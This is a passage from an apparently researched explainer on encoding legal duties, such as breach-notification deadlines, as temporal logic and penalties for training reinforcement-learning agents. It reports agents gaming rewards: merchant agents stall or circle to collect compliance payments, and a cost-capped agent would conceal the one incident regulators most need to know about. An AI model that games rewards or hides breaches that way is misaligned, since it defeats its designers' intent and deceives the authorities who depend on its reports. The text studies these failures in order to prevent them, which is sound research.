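Article 33 is closer to the murder case. Reasons help the authority judge a delay, but they do not excuse a delay the company could have avoided. If the agent only had to satisfy "if late, give reasons", it could send every notification late and attach an explanation. It could also satisfy the rule by never notifying, as the last row of the table shows, because the rule applies only when a notification is sent late.

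The designer can avoid this by keeping the duties separate and adding a third, which requires a company that misses the deadline to notify anyway. If each duty has its own violation specification, a late notification with reasons counts as one breach, while a late notification without reasons and a failure ever to notify each count as two. Training methods that attach a penalty to each violation specification can preserve these differences.

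The same dilemma appeared when Neufeld and colleagues applied their rules to an earlier version of the merchant game. The merchant had to avoid areas where bandits attack but, if attacked, had to negotiate by handing over its goods. Under full compliance it could not leave home, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. When they dropped the duty to avoid danger, the most profitable route went through both dangerous areas, one of which the merchant could have avoided. A run-time filter called a normative supervisor, which chooses the lesser evil when no compliant action exists, produced the behaviour they wanted.

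### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic represents exceptions directly. It starts with facts and rules, some of which are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions hold unless something defeats them. A superiority relation determines which rule wins when two conflict. The privacy act, leaving aside the defence in Section 2, needs four rules:

- r1: A is forbidden.
- r2: If C, then A is permitted.
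- r3: D is forbidden.
- r4: If A is permitted, then D is permitted.

Rule r2 is superior to r1, and r4 is superior to r3. The company has collected both kinds of information without a court order, so the facts are A and D. The derivation is short:

1. C is not a fact, so r2 does not apply. Nothing defeats r1, so A is forbidden.
2. No rule permits A, so r4 does not apply.
3. Nothing defeats r3, so D is forbidden.
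4. D is a fact, so the company has breached the ban on collecting medical information.

Lawyers give the same answer. Collecting personal information does not affect whether the company was permitted to collect it, but in Governatori's temporal version the collection itself made ◇A true.

If the company has a court order, C becomes a fact. Rule r2 then defeats r1, r4 defeats r3, and the rules no longer imply a breach. Adding a fact has removed an earlier conclusion. This cannot happen in LTL, where anything that follows from a set of formulas still follows when more formulas are added.

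A designer can imitate an exception in LTL by writing it into the condition of the duty. For Article 33, the trigger "aware" becomes "aware ∧ ¬risk unlikely". Neufeld and colleagues describe this approach as possibly tedious but not impossible. The approach becomes harder when exceptions have their own exceptions, because the designer has to work out every combination in advance.

Rule-based logics can also handle time and breaches. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance*, added time to a logic of violations to represent chains of duties in which each later duty compensates for a breach of the one before. For example, a contract might require a buyer to pay by Friday. If the buyer misses that deadline, they must pay with interest within a month, and if they fail to do that, they must return the goods.

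### Computing the forbidden states

Neufeld and colleagues combine the two approaches by using defeasible logic to write the temporal formula. Their algorithm treats each possible set of labels as facts and runs a theorem prover called SPINdle to find which obligations follow. If something is obligatory and the prover cannot derive that it is true, the algorithm adds the set to a list of forbidden states. The resulting formula requires the agent to avoid all of them. This partly answers Governatori's objection, because people write the rules and the prover works out which states breach them.

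Take three labels for Article 33: "deadline" (the 72 hours are over), "sent" (the company has notified the authority) and "low risk". One rule requires "sent" at the deadline, and a stronger rule permits the company not to notify if the risk is low. Of the eight possible sets of labels, only the set containing "deadline" alone is a breach. The correct formula is therefore

□¬(deadline ∧ ¬sent ∧ ¬low risk).

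The formula that Neufeld and colleagues print lists only the labels present in a forbidden set, not the absent ones. Here it would give □¬deadline, which forbids the deadline from ever arriving, even if the company has already notified. To preserve exceptions, an implementation has to include the absent labels too.

The algorithm checks each state separately, so in this example "sent" must stay true after the notification goes out, and a separate counter must supply the "deadline" label.

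The running time depends mainly on the number of labels. With n labels there are 2ⁿ sets, so 10 labels require 1,024 calls to the theorem prover and 20 require 1,048,576. If each call took a millisecond, 20 labels would take about 17 minutes and 30 would take more than 12 days. The algorithm runs only once, before training, unless the rules change, in which case it must run again.

Duties about actions, such as stopping at a red light, need a second algorithm that adds each possible action to the facts and reruns the prover. The final formula still refers only to states, so it has to describe an action by what is true before and after it.

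Neufeld and colleagues tested this on an "environmentally friendly" merchant, who could pick up wood only if it was not already carrying any. The formula described picking up wood as being in a cell with wood and then in a cell from which the merchant has collected something. The best route that satisfied it ended with exactly one piece of wood, as intended. They then banned felling trees except when the merchant was permitted to pick up wood. This made one permission depend on another, which is the structure on which Governatori's translation failed, and the resulting behaviour was again correct.

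But describing actions by their effects can forbid too much. The formula represented felling as a change from "at a tree" to "at wood". Walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lay would produce the same change, so a merchant carrying wood could not take that step.

These results show that the formulas can express the intended rules, but not that an agent can learn to follow them. The software for enforcing the formulas was still under development, so Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant routes by hand, in a game with no element of chance.

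### Joining time and exceptions in one logic

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines time, duties and exceptions in a single language, DeoTEL. DeoTEL distinguishes evidence that something is false from a lack of evidence that it is true. For example, explicit permission to park differs from the absence of a known ban. Exceptions rely on this distinction because a duty can apply by default unless there is explicit permission to do otherwise.

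DeoTEL handles deadlines with a "repeater", a label that copies itself from one step to the next until a stopping condition occurs. For a maintenance obligation, the repeater creates a new duty at every step until the deadline, even after a breach. For an achievement obligation, it creates a duty only when the agent performs the act or the deadline arrives, so the rule is fulfilled or violated only once. Notifying in the deadline hour itself is on time under this definition, unlike under the standard violation formula. Another rule can cancel a repeater before the deadline.

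Soldà and colleagues illustrate the logic with pandemic rules. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are already in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report this before they test negative. Anyone who violates quarantine must not report that they are in quarantine, and must pay a fine by the end of the month. The end of the lockdown cancels the duties to quarantine and report, and people may leave quarantine temporarily in an emergency.

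Suppose someone tests positive in quarantine, puts off reporting their quarantine and then leaves. If they are still out when the negative test arrives, they must report the quarantine because the deadline has come, but must not report it because they are violating it. Standard deontic logic treats these two duties as a contradiction. DeoTEL allows both once it is known whether the person reported, since they have then violated one of the duties. Without that information, the contradiction remains.

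The same features suit Article 33. A designer could write notification as a default duty with a deadline, low risk as an exception, and a missed deadline as triggering a duty to notify late and give reasons for the delay. In DeoTEL, an act can be both obligatory and not done without the contradiction that this produced in Governatori's translation.

Because of this expressive power, the memory needed to decide whether a set of DeoTEL rules has a model grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the size of the set. Soldà and colleagues identify a restricted version that is easier to compute with, and a program can translate it into LTL without an exponential increase in size. This restricted version covers all the examples in their paper.

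The translation is consistent with the impossibility proof because it does not need a single formula to represent both a duty and compliance with it. It turns "notification is obligatory" into an extra label, which can be true whether or not the company notifies. A breach is then a combination of labels: notification is obligatory and the company has not notified.

This separation could help in training an agent, because a reward function could penalise the step at which a duty and its breach appear together. Soldà and colleagues had not built such a system. They planned to implement the logic with an existing solver, telingo, and considered only rules for a single agent. They reported no training experiments, so it is unknown how many states a realistic set of rules would add to an agent's decision process.

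## How does a rule about past events become a training signal?

A violation specification separates runs that breach a rule from runs that don't, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward after every action. To produce that reward, researchers run the rule's automaton alongside the environment, give the agent the automaton's state as an input, and reward or penalize the agent when the automaton reaches a final state.

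### Building the extended MDP

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it. The designer creates an extended MDP by adding the missing history to the state, in this case whether a request is open.

For example, the rule that confidentiality measures must come before the disclosure of a trade secret becomes an automaton with three states: "no measures yet", "safe" and "violated", which is final.

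1. Each state of the extended MDP is a pair (q, s), where q is the automaton's state and s is the environment's. With n rules it becomes (q₁, …, qₙ, s).
2. The agent observes (q, s) and chooses an action a. The environment moves to its next state with the same probabilities as before.
3. The automaton reads the labels of s together with the action and moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s) ∪ {a}). L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition table.
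4. The agent receives R′(q, s, a) = R(s, a) + Σrᵢ. The sum covers every rule whose automaton has just reached a final state, and rᵢ is negative if the designer wants to penalise that event.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 5 for disclosure and −1 for adopting the measures, with a penalty of 20 for disclosing before the measures are adopted. Disclosure then yields 5 − 20 = −15 in the state (no measures yet, request pending) and 5 in the state (measures adopted, request pending). With a discount factor of 0.9, adopting the measures and then disclosing yields −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent has an incentive to adopt the measures first.

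Brafman and colleagues show that the extended MDP is equivalent to the original problem with its history-dependent rewards. Corresponding states have the same transition probabilities and corresponding traces earn the same rewards, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. This means a designer can use ordinary methods such as Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each state. Nobody has to write out the extended MDP in full, because the program only needs to advance each automaton by one step and add its state to the agent's observation.

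The construction also adds no more memory than necessary, since every such automaton has a unique smallest form. If the legislature adds a rule, the designer can add an automaton for it without changing the others.

However, the equivalence result guarantees only that the best policy in the extended MDP is the best one for the rewards the designer chose. That policy can still break the rule if the penalty is too small. If the penalty for early disclosure were 1 instead of 20, disclosing at once would be worth 4, more than the 3.5 for disclosing lawfully.

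A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward on each transition, and the agent observes its state, as in the construction above. That construction amounts to one small reward machine per rule, each giving a fixed reward when it reaches a final state. Research on reward machines has produced techniques for speeding up learning, but Neufeld and colleagues expect that these techniques would need significant adaptation to handle norms.

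### The restraining bolt

In the Star Wars films, owners fit droids with a "restraining bolt" to limit what they can do. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used the name for a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward, that an outside authority adds to an agent with its own task. The agent earns each extra reward when the trace satisfies the corresponding formula.

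The authority and the agent may observe different facts. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party must not give alcohol to minors. The restraining bolt has access to the guests' ages, but it sends the robot only the automaton's state and the reward. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can still learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton's state.

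The proof relies on the strong assumption that the hidden facts don't help predict the next step once the robot's observation, the automaton's state and the action are known. This is reasonable if the same guest always stands in the same place, because the robot can learn which places to avoid. But if the guests change every evening and nothing the robot observes reveals their ages, it has to guess. An incident agent that cannot observe the risk assessment would have the same problem with the exception in Article 33.

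The experiments mostly concerned rules about order. In the arcade game Breakout, the agent had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. In a children's game on a five-by-seven grid, a simulated robot had to visit coloured cells in a prescribed order of colours. The agents learned both tasks, some within minutes and others in an hour. But De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy consistent with the rule, so the results show that agents can learn such rules but give little evidence of how reliably they do so in a fixed time.

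### Why paying for compliance can make an agent stall

Clearing bricks in order is a goal that the agent eventually reaches, whereas the compliance specification of a conditional duty, such as □(β → α), is true from the first step unless the agent breaches the duty. A bolt that rewards the agent whenever the formula is true of the trace so far therefore does so at every step, even if the duty never arises. Neufeld and colleagues noticed that their agents went round in circles to collect these rewards, and they built a small example to explain why.

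A merchant starts in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out, gather ore from a rock and wood from a tree, and sell both at a market. Each item earns 50 when the merchant gathers it and 100 when it sells it. The rule forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r for each step of compliance. The merchant can obey, take the wood anyway, or stay where it is and make 15 futile attempts to escape, after which it loses 50. The values of these policies are:

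V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(take wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(stall) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

For the merchant to obey and finish its task, the first value must exceed both of the others.

1. Obeying beats taking wood if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 when γ = 0.9.
2. Obeying beats stalling if r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵. With γ = 0.9 this is 1.428r < 85.66, so r must be below 59.99.

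No reward meets both conditions. The totals for two possible rewards show what happens instead:

| Policy | Task reward alone | Total if r = 50 | Total if r = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75 | 401 | 792 |
| Take wood | 143 | 436 | 787 |
| Stall | −10 | 387 | 863 |

At 50 the merchant takes the wood, and at 110 it stalls.

The figure of 103.14 assumes that the merchant loses only one payment by taking wood. Strictly, the compliance formula stays false for the rest of the run, so the merchant would lose six payments and a reward above about 22.0 would deter it. But the merchant could also wait for a while and then finish the task, an option the example leaves out. Doing so is worthwhile whenever r is above about 21.6, so there is still no reward that works, though the margin is much narrower.

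A discount factor of γ = 0.8 could solve the problem in this example, because a reward of 78 would then meet both conditions. Neufeld and colleagues object that designers may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task. A low discount factor also gives distant deadlines almost no influence on the agent. At 0.8, a penalty 72 steps away has about one ten-millionth of its full weight.

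The original restraining bolt offers another solution, because its formulas can include a label for the end of the run and give the reward only then. If the merchant received r once, together with the proceeds of the sale, any r above about 194 would make it obey, and stalling would only delay the reward. This suits short tasks, but in a long run a single breach forfeits the whole reward, and the agent then has no reason to avoid further breaches.

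### Charging for breaches

Neufeld and colleagues reversed the method. Their normative restraining bolt is a set of violation specifications, each with a penalty, and it gives no reward for compliance. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s analysed an obligation as something whose breach brings a sanction.

With a penalty p for taking wood, the values in the example become 75 for obeying, 143 − 0.656p for taking wood and −10 for stalling. The merchant still obeys if p exceeds 103.14, but there is no longer an upper limit on p because waiting earns nothing.

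An agent may still do nothing to avoid a penalty. In a later version of the merchant game, every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues found that an agent whose only rule prohibited entering dangerous areas circled near its home until time ran out. It set off once they added a higher-priority duty to reach the market before sundown. Doing nothing often satisfies a prohibition, so a designer who wants the agent to act needs either a large enough reward for the task or a duty that requires action.

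### Resetting the automaton after a breach

A violation specification begins with "eventually", so once it is true it stays true. If the automaton remained in its final state, the program would penalize the agent at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 per step would come to a discounted total of 1,000 over an endless run. The agent would also have no incentive to avoid breaking the rule again, since the penalties would continue whatever it did.

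The program therefore resets the automaton after each breach. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns the automaton to its initial state, so the agent receives only one penalty for a missed deadline.

Maintenance obligations need a different reset because the duty continues after a violation. Suppose a company discovers a data breach at hour 0 and must preserve its logs until the investigation closes at hour 30. The logs are missing from hour 10 through hour 12, and the company then restores them from a backup. If the automaton returned to its initial state at hour 10, the duty would not apply again until the company discovered another data breach, and the agent could delete the remaining logs without a penalty. The program instead returns the automaton to its state just before the violation, so the duty remains in force. The agent receives three penalties, one for each hour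 without logs.

This reset gives wrong results at both the start and the end of the duty. If the logs are missing in the hour the investigation closes, the automaton registers a breach and returns to "duty in force", so the duty continues past its deadline. If the logs are missing in the hour of discovery, the automaton returns to "no duty", the state before the breach. The agent is then penalized once and the automaton stops tracking the duty, unless the discovery label stays true. A designer can avoid both errors by moving the automaton to the state it would have reached if the logs had been there.

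### Permissions as refunds

A permission has no violation specification, so Neufeld and colleagues represent it as a refund. If taking wood costs 100, a permission to take wood when carrying none becomes a second formula,

◇(at tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood),

with a reward of plus 100. When the merchant takes its first piece, the penalty and the refund cancel out. When it takes a second, only the penalty applies.

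The refund and the penalty must fall in the same step. Article 33 makes an exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk. Suppose the program gave the refund when the company assessed the risk at hour 10, but applied the penalty for not notifying the authority at hour 73. With γ = 0.99, the penalty discounted back to hour 10 would have only 53 percent of its full weight, so the agent would gain almost half the refund by relying on the exception. The refund formula should therefore become true only when the deadline passes without a notification and the risk is low. If it also became true when a company notified the authority unnecessarily, the agent would receive a refund for a penalty it had never incurred.

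### What the merchant learned

In their 2024 case studies, Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent to play the merchant game. Without any rules, it took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits. They then trained it for 5,000 runs under each of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Penalties | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas, and hand over the goods if attacked in one | 5 for entering, 120 for not handing over the goods | Crosses the one dangerous area it cannot avoid, hands over its goods there and avoids the next |
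| Take no wood, except when carrying none | 100, with a refund of 100 | Takes exactly one piece of wood |
| Reach the market before sundown | 50 | Takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives in time |

The first case is the contrary-to-duty problem that a single compliance formula could not solve. Separate penalties solve it here. Neufeld and colleagues report that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, because it would have been receiving the penalty for the first one anyway. To get this result, they also had to configure the game so that the merchant always moved towards the market.

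The evidence is modest. The paper shows the routes the agent took on one small map but reports no violation rates over repeated training runs. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error.

### Why distant deadlines are hard to learn

Sundown is a few moves away in the merchant game, but a 72-hour deadline with hourly steps is 72 moves away. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 72 moves away has a weight of 0.9⁷², or about 0.0005, so it would have to be almost 2,000 to outweigh an immediate loss of 1 in reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is about 0.485, and a penalty slightly above 2 would be enough.

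This matters more when compliance takes longer. If the agent can write and send a notification within an hour, it can wait until the last hour, when the penalty is one step away and has nearly its full weight. If the notification needs 48 hours of investigation, the agent has to start when the penalty is about 48 steps away. A penalty of 100 then counts for about 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 62 at 0.99.

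Discounting can also distort the choice between breaches. The guarantee that a single policy can minimise violations of compatible norms applies only to the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two breaches seven steps from now count for slightly less than one breach today, though a court would be unlikely to weigh them that way.

Even with a discount factor close to 1, the agent has to work out which of its earlier decisions led to the penalty, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In basic Q-learning, each update changes the value of one action using the estimated value of the next state. After the first missed deadline, only the value of the last action changes. Each further run can carry the information back one more step, so it takes more than 70 runs to reach a decision 72 steps earlier. De Giacomo and colleagues reduced both the discounting and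 credit assignment problems in their experiments. They used a discount factor of 0.999, at which a reward 72 steps away keeps 93 percent of its weight, and a learning method that looks 100 steps ahead in each update.

They also used reward shaping, which gives the agent part of the reward early, as the automaton gets closer to a final state. Careless shaping can teach the agent to collect the early rewards and ignore the goal. The standard safeguard is to give each state a "potential" Φ and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step. When these additions are discounted and summed over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If every run starts in the same state and the potential at the end is zero, the total is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

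For Article 33, a designer could set the potential to minus the number of hours since the company became aware of the breach, and to zero once it has notified the authority. With γ = 0.99, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.99 for the first hour without notification, and a reward of 50 if it notified the authority after 50 such hours. After discounting, the hourly penalties and the reward cancel exactly, but the agent receives a signal in the first hour instead of the seventy-third.

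### Learning to pay before leaving the shop

Such intermediate signals can matter a lot, as an early test of temporal norms in a larger environment shows. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) trained a simulated robot to buy a battery. It had to pick up the battery and no other item, then pay at the cash register. It received a reward of 1 only when it had satisfied every norm, and each run lasted at most 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away had a weight of only 0.007.

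The robot learned to do this in a shop with three items. With 13 items, only one of ten training attempts succeeded within four million steps (the paper once calls them "episodes", but its plots count steps). Almost all attempts succeeded when Tomic and colleagues cut the robot's observations from 162 numbers to 39 by keeping details only of the objects the norms mentioned.

Tomic and colleagues then tried shaping, and made the task harder by requiring the robot to leave through the door after paying. There were now five norms, and the robot earned 0.2 for satisfying each one, plus the reward of 1 for satisfying them all. Because a robot could break one rule about order and still collect the rewards for the other norms, they stopped the 0.2 rewards after a violation in one version and ended the run at once in another. Both versions improved learning even with the full observations, and ending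 the run worked slightly better, but four million steps were not enough for every attempt to reach a near-optimal policy. Shaping combined with the simplified observations gave the best results.

These results are from 2019. Shaping is not always necessary. In 2026 Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues used penalties alone to train agents to meet a deadline, although some agents that learned from images failed when the late penalty conflicted with another rule.

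If a run ends at the first violation, the agent cannot learn legal duties that arise from a breach, because it never experiences what happens afterwards. An incident agent trained this way would never practise sending a late notification with reasons for the delay.

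## How large must penalties be when rules conflict with the task or with each other?

A normative restraining bolt sets a numerical penalty for each breach, and the agent weighs that penalty against what it could gain by breaching. Suppose the incident agent loses 20 whenever it notifies the authority late. Preparing a notification takes time away from restoring servers, which reduces its reward by 5 in an ordinary week and by 30 during a major outage. The agent will notify on time in ordinary weeks and break the law during major outages. Raising the penalty to 25 doesn't change this. At 31 the agent notifies on time in both cases, but it would still notify late in an outage severe enough that preparing the notification reduced its reward by more than 31.

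### Prices and prohibitions

Lawyers tend to see law as commands backed by threats, while economists tend to see it as a list of charges for harming others. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, tried to connect the two views. According to a 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation*, he defined a price as money due for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. Under a price, the amount owed rises gradually with the activity, but costs jump at the edge of a prohibition because the full sanction applies as soon as someone crosses it.

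People therefore respond differently to sanctions and prices. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, so a moderate change in their size has little effect, while moving the line between legal and illegal has a large effect. With a price, many people are close to the point where the activity stops being worthwhile, so a small change in the amount affects what they do.

A violation specification has the jump that Cooter describes, because an agent that notifies in hour 72 receives no penalty and one that notifies in hour 73 receives the full penalty. But a reward function has no separate category for forbidden acts, so the penalty works as a sanction only if it exceeds every gain the agent could make from the breach. A smaller penalty is a price. Raising the penalty further above that threshold does not change the agent's behavior. The merchant leaves the wood alone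 whether the penalty is slightly over 103.14 or 1,000.

Cooter advised using sanctions where officials know what behaviour they want but cannot easily measure the harm in each case, and prices where the reverse is true. Article 33 fits the first description because the legislature has chosen 72 hours and the harm from one late report is hard to measure. A designer should therefore not set the penalty equal to the company's expected fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An agent trained on that penalty would stay silent whenever discovery was unlikely.

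### How large is large enough?

The simplest response is to choose an enormous penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, worked out how large it has to be if the designer knows only the range of the task reward. Their formula sets the penalty at

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

or at −R_min if that is larger. D is the longest time, on average, that a run can last under any policy that eventually finishes. C measures how much control the agent has, as the smallest effect that a change of policy has on the chance of a safe ending. The reasoning is that an agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D from a riskier policy. If that policy adds at least C to the chance of a breach, the penalty multiplied by C has to outweigh the gain.

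If the incident agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 per hour and a run lasts up to 200 hours, the penalty must exceed 200 when the agent fully controls the outcome. The penalty must exceed 2,000 when the agent's choices shift the chance of a breach by as little as 10 percentage points. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies regardless of the task reward. This claim is too strong, because no penalty is needed if the safest policy also earns the most reward.

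The formula assumes that rewards are not discounted and that a breach ends the run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers discounted rewards. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses an amount K at every later step. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one when

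K > (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty K must exceed 1.9 if the unsafe state follows within 10 steps, but about 1,970 if it can take 72 steps.

Penalties can also be too large. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world, agents with small penalties ended up in the lava more often, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The discounted formula also assumes that a safe action always leads to another safe state, but when there are several rules, every available action may break one of them. A huge penalty on one rule can then push the agent into breaking another that matters more.

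### Capping the average number of breaches

In a constrained MDP, the designer sets a cap d on the expected number of breaches per run instead of choosing a penalty. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the cap. Many training methods still use a penalty internally but adjust it automatically, raising it while the average number of breaches is above the cap and lowering it when the average falls below.

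However, the cap limits an average. Suppose d is 0.01 and the agent handles 100 incidents, one per run. It notifies the authority properly of 99 and deliberately conceals the other. The average is exactly 0.01, so the policy satisfies the constraint, even though the agent was certain to breach the rule in that one run. Since the agent also maximises its reward, it will conceal the incident where doing so increases its reward most, which is likely to be the one the authority would most want to know about.

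Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, make the same point about costs that add up over a run. If 90 runs out of 100 have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the average of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but each of the bad runs reaches four times the budget. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. The worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

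Those figures need care because in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost was over budget too. Only one combination had an average within budget but worst runs over it. Its average cost was 19 and its cost in the worst tenth of runs was 139, and it earned 2.9 on a task where three other algorithms earned about 25. When the constraints were made stricter on that task, the agents' returns fell towards zero before the worst runs came within budget. On some simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst runs within budget while still performing the task.

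*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version in which the total cost must stay at or below the cap with probability 1. A cap of zero then prohibits every breach, but no policy can satisfy it if even the most careful one has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach.

### Ranking the rules

Designers can instead use a lexicographic order, which minimizes breaches of each rule in order of importance. The agent first finds the policies with the fewest expected breaches of the top rule. Among those, it keeps the ones with the fewest expected breaches of the second rule, and so on. It then chooses the remaining policy with the highest task reward.

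In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues call a set of violation specifications with such a ranking an "ordered normative restraining bolt". The designer supplies the ranking, and an algorithm computes the penalties:

1. It treats each rule as a separate objective. Every policy π then has a list of values V(π) = (V₁, …, V_N, V_task), where Vᵢ is minus the expected discounted number of breaches of rule i.
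2. It finds every policy that is best for some choice of penalties. These policies form the "convex hull". The method, convex hull value iteration, works backwards from later rewards to earlier ones like ordinary value iteration, but stores a set of value lists for each state instead of a single number.
3. From the hull it picks the policy π* that comes first in the lexicographic order.
4. It solves a linear program, which finds the smallest total of penalties that makes π* the best policy.

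With w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1), the linear program is:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w·V(π*) ≥ w·V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the hull, and every rᵢ > 0.

The small margin ε prevents ties. Strictly, the inequalities must hold in every state, but in practice imposing them only in the states where a run can begin is enough.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists, even if the rules conflict, and that every policy optimal under the computed penalties respects the ranking. Without a ranking, they can guarantee a policy that minimises breaches of every rule at once only if each state has at least one action that is best for all the rules.

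Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) states that the guarantee holds "so long as an agent learns optimal behaviour", which an agent may not do if its training stops early. Convex hull value iteration also needs the environment's transition probabilities, which a designer who relies on trial and error often lacks. Even when the guarantee holds, the fewest possible breaches may still be more than zero.

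### Why the less important rule had the larger penalty

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the merchant that had circled near its home to avoid dangerous areas. They ranked the duty to reach the market before sundown above the ban on entering those areas. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the sundown deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, then went around the second, although the route through it offered more resources.

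The less important rule has almost four times the penalty, and Neufeld and colleagues do not comment on this. The linear program finds penalties that are just large enough, and their size depends on what the agent gains from each breach, which may explain the difference. An invented example with three policies and no discounting shows the effect.

| Policy | Task reward | Misses sundown | Dangerous areas entered | Total with penalties of 12 and 51 | Total with penalties of 12 and 100 |
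|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | Yes | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 40 | No | 1 | −11 | −60 |
| Cross both | 90 | No | 2 | −12 | −110 |

The ranking selects the second policy. This policy beats crossing both areas only if the danger penalty exceeds the extra 50 in task reward. For it to beat staying at home, the sundown penalty only needs to exceed the danger penalty minus 40, because the merchant already has a reason to reach the market.

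The last column shows why a designer cannot raise a penalty just to be safe. With a danger penalty of 100, the merchant stays at home and breaks the more important rule. The sundown penalty would have to exceed 60 to prevent this.

A rule's penalty can also change a lot when the other rules change. For the merchant that must hand over its goods if attacked, the algorithm set penalties of only 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods. Neufeld and colleagues had earlier chosen 5 and 120 by hand. The first penalty is probably so low because a merchant that must give up its goods gains little from entering a dangerous area.

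### What the calculation costs

Computing the two penalties for the sundown case took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and up to 256 GB of memory. This happens only once, before training, but in the worst case the hull contains as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of combined environment and automaton states. For two actions, ten environment states and the 73-state automaton for Article 33, that is 2⁷³⁰, a number with 220 digits. The real hull is usually far smaller, and a program can leave out states that the agent never reaches, but a 72-hour counter is still a poor fit for this method.

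An agent can also learn to follow the ranking without anyone computing penalties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward signal first and a second only as far as the first allows, and proves that they converge to policies that respect this order.

### When a rule changes after training

Neufeld and colleagues' agent learns to estimate future breaches of each rule separately, so a designer can suspend a rule after training by setting its penalty to zero, and restore it later. The designer may need to solve the linear program again, but does not need to recompute the hull.

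In their test, the merchant was forbidden to take wood, but a permission to take one piece took effect after 15 steps. The algorithm set both the penalty and the permission's refund at 88.1. The merchant passed the first tree without taking anything, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and took no more after that.

Switching has limits. The agent learned its estimates assuming it would keep behaving as it did under the old rules. If it uses them to choose actions under new rules, it should do at least as well as its old policy would, but it may miss a better plan that requires several changes together. A new rule, such as a notification deadline extended from 72 to 96 hours, also needs its own automaton, which means a new extended MDP, a new hull and more training. A company that expects the extension could train the agent with both deadlines from the beginning and switch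 when the law changes.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

For larger environments, Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties in their 2026 paper instead of computing exact ones. They used a version of Pac-Man with a small maze, 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man wins the game and gains 500 points by eating all the food, and loses the game and 500 points if a ghost catches him. After eating either of the two power pellets, he can eat ghosts for 200 points each, so a rule against eating them conflicts directly with the goal of scoring points.

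They combined four norms into six sets of rules. The first forbids eating ghosts, the second permits eating the blue one, and the third requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. The fourth, a contrary-to-duty obligation, requires him to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

For each set, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five agents with each combination, let each agent play 1,000 games, and used the results to choose the next combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains every agent for that long needs about 2,500 core hours, though many agents can train in parallel.

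For the ban on eating ghosts, the best penalty was 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. As the penalty rose, breaches and the score both fell and then levelled off, much as Cooter would expect once a price has become a sanction. When rules conflicted, agents given too large a penalty for eating ghosts missed the 100-point deadline more often.

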